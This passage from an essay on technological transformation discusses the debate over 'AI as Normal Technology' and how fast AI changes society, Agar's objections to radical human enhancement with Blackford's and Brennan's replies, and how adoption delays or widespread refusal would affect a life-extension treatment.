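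They also disagree about whether learning from the real world must be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, with a game-playing program that mastered chess in hours. A program can play millions of games against itself, but an unsafe car can't practise freely on public roads. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how much data present systems need rather than from a fixed limit. That seems right about driving, but it applies less to drug trials, where researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

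However this dispute turns out, slow institutions can postpone transformative change for a long time, but they can prevent it only if they keep falling further behind. Suppose capability doubles every ten years and society always takes 30 years to make full use of it. Society will then be using an eighth of the latest capability, but the capability it uses will still double every ten years. For that growth to stop, the delay would have to lengthen by a full year every year.

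Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI's effects will stay small. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) announced a talk in which Narayanan would argue that the effects of advanced AI, "even if transformative, will unfold slowly". *AI as Normal Technology* does not look beyond the period it describes, arguing that people will be better placed to anticipate the next stage when they reach it. Readers have often taken the essay to mean that the change will be small. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* summarises it as holding that AI is very unlikely to transform the condition of humanity. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a blog post, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not understating AI's impact but then understate it.

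Some of the confusion comes from the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that if machines had humanlike minds, people would have to argue about whether they were conscious and deserved legal rights. A society having that argument would not be normal in any ordinary sense, even if the change had taken 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor do make one claim that sounds like a limit on what AI can eventually do. As AI Futures Project reads them, they doubt that AI can far surpass the best humans outside simple domains such as chess. That claim could be false even if adoption is as slow as they expect.

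### Rejecting radical change as undesirable

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to transformative change but does not deny that it is possible. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, quotes his definitions. Moderate enhancement raises important human abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", while radical enhancement raises them far beyond those levels. Agar's examples of what is currently possible are Albert Einstein, the sprinter Usain Bolt and Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. He supports moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, such as a lifespan of 500 years, as excessive.

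*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) sets out Agar's reasons against radical enhancement. A radically enhanced person might find their earlier life so dull and irrelevant that their former self would in effect have died. Enhanced people might claim a higher moral status and treat everyone else as humans now treat animals. Unenhanced scientists would no longer understand the answers to their own questions, and unenhanced spectators would find superhuman sport hard to care about. Agar also argues that people should judge radical enhancement by their current values, because afterwards they might be glad they did it whether or not it was a mistake.

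Blackford doubts that Agar can base so much of his argument on human values. People disagree about values, and those they share may include a wish to escape human limits. Few people think it important that their values never change, and people often make choices that will change them, such as having children or training as doctors. Agar predicts that people who no longer aged would become so afraid of accidents that they would live more restricted lives. De Grey, who campaigns against ageing, agrees and has admitted to a fear of driving, but Blackford suspects that this fear is just a personal quirk.

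Blackford accepts part of Agar's case. Nobody can yet ask a radically enhanced person what it is like, whereas a prospective parent can watch other parents. He therefore wants people to reach radical enhancement through moderate steps, stopping after each to see how it went.

Brennan develops this into an argument about values and accumulated change. If each generation raised the maximum lifespan by 10 percent, starting from Calment's 122 years, each would regard its own improvement as moderate, but the fifteenth would have a maximum of about 510 years. To keep the change moderate for each person, Brennan would have parents choose the accumulated enhancements before birth or in infancy, when a child has not yet formed values to lose. He would let any generation stop, and would require it to stop if the only available next step were a large one.

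Whether Agar can resist this depends on what "currently" means. If it means what was possible when he wrote in 2014, enhancement has to stop soon after it starts, but if the standard moves forward with each generation, moderate enhancement can lead to the radical kind. Agar could insist on the fixed standard, but people born into a society where living to 200 is ordinary would have little reason to adopt it.

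Brennan also considers the objection that nobody can say which step makes the total change radical, just as nobody can say which grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap. He replies that heaps still exist, and that a thousand-year life is clearly radical. The same reply answers the objection that Bostrom's criteria set arbitrary cutoffs. Brennan concedes that something would be lost even if the change were gradual, because distant descendants might care no more about us than we do about *Homo erectus*.

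### Denying transformation without a ceiling

Suppose there is no ceiling on technology below what physics permits, and physics permits people to stop ageing. Then people will eventually be able to do it. Someone who still denies that life will ever change fundamentally has to believe that the ability will go unused, either because institutions delay it forever or because people refuse it. If people do use it, they will live far longer. Gordon's argument doesn't show that this effect would be small, because much longer life is itself one of the fundamental changes in question.

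The claim that further technological progress will matter little is convincing for plumbing and air travel, where people already have most of what technology can give them, but much less convincing for ageing, where they have very little of it.

A believer in bounded progress could answer that even a 500-year life would still contain love, rivalry and grief. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out a change in the basic conditions of people's lives. Bostrom also allows that some things could stay the same, and mentions Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy is the final form of government. Fukuyama later added that technology that altered human nature might undermine this thesis.

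Refusal would have to be very widespread to keep those conditions as they are. Suppose a treatment lets people live for 500 years instead of 80, and nine out of ten people in every generation refuse it. If the number of births stays constant, life expectancy settles at 122, far below Bostrom's threshold. But because the treated people live so much longer, they eventually make up about 41 percent of the population.
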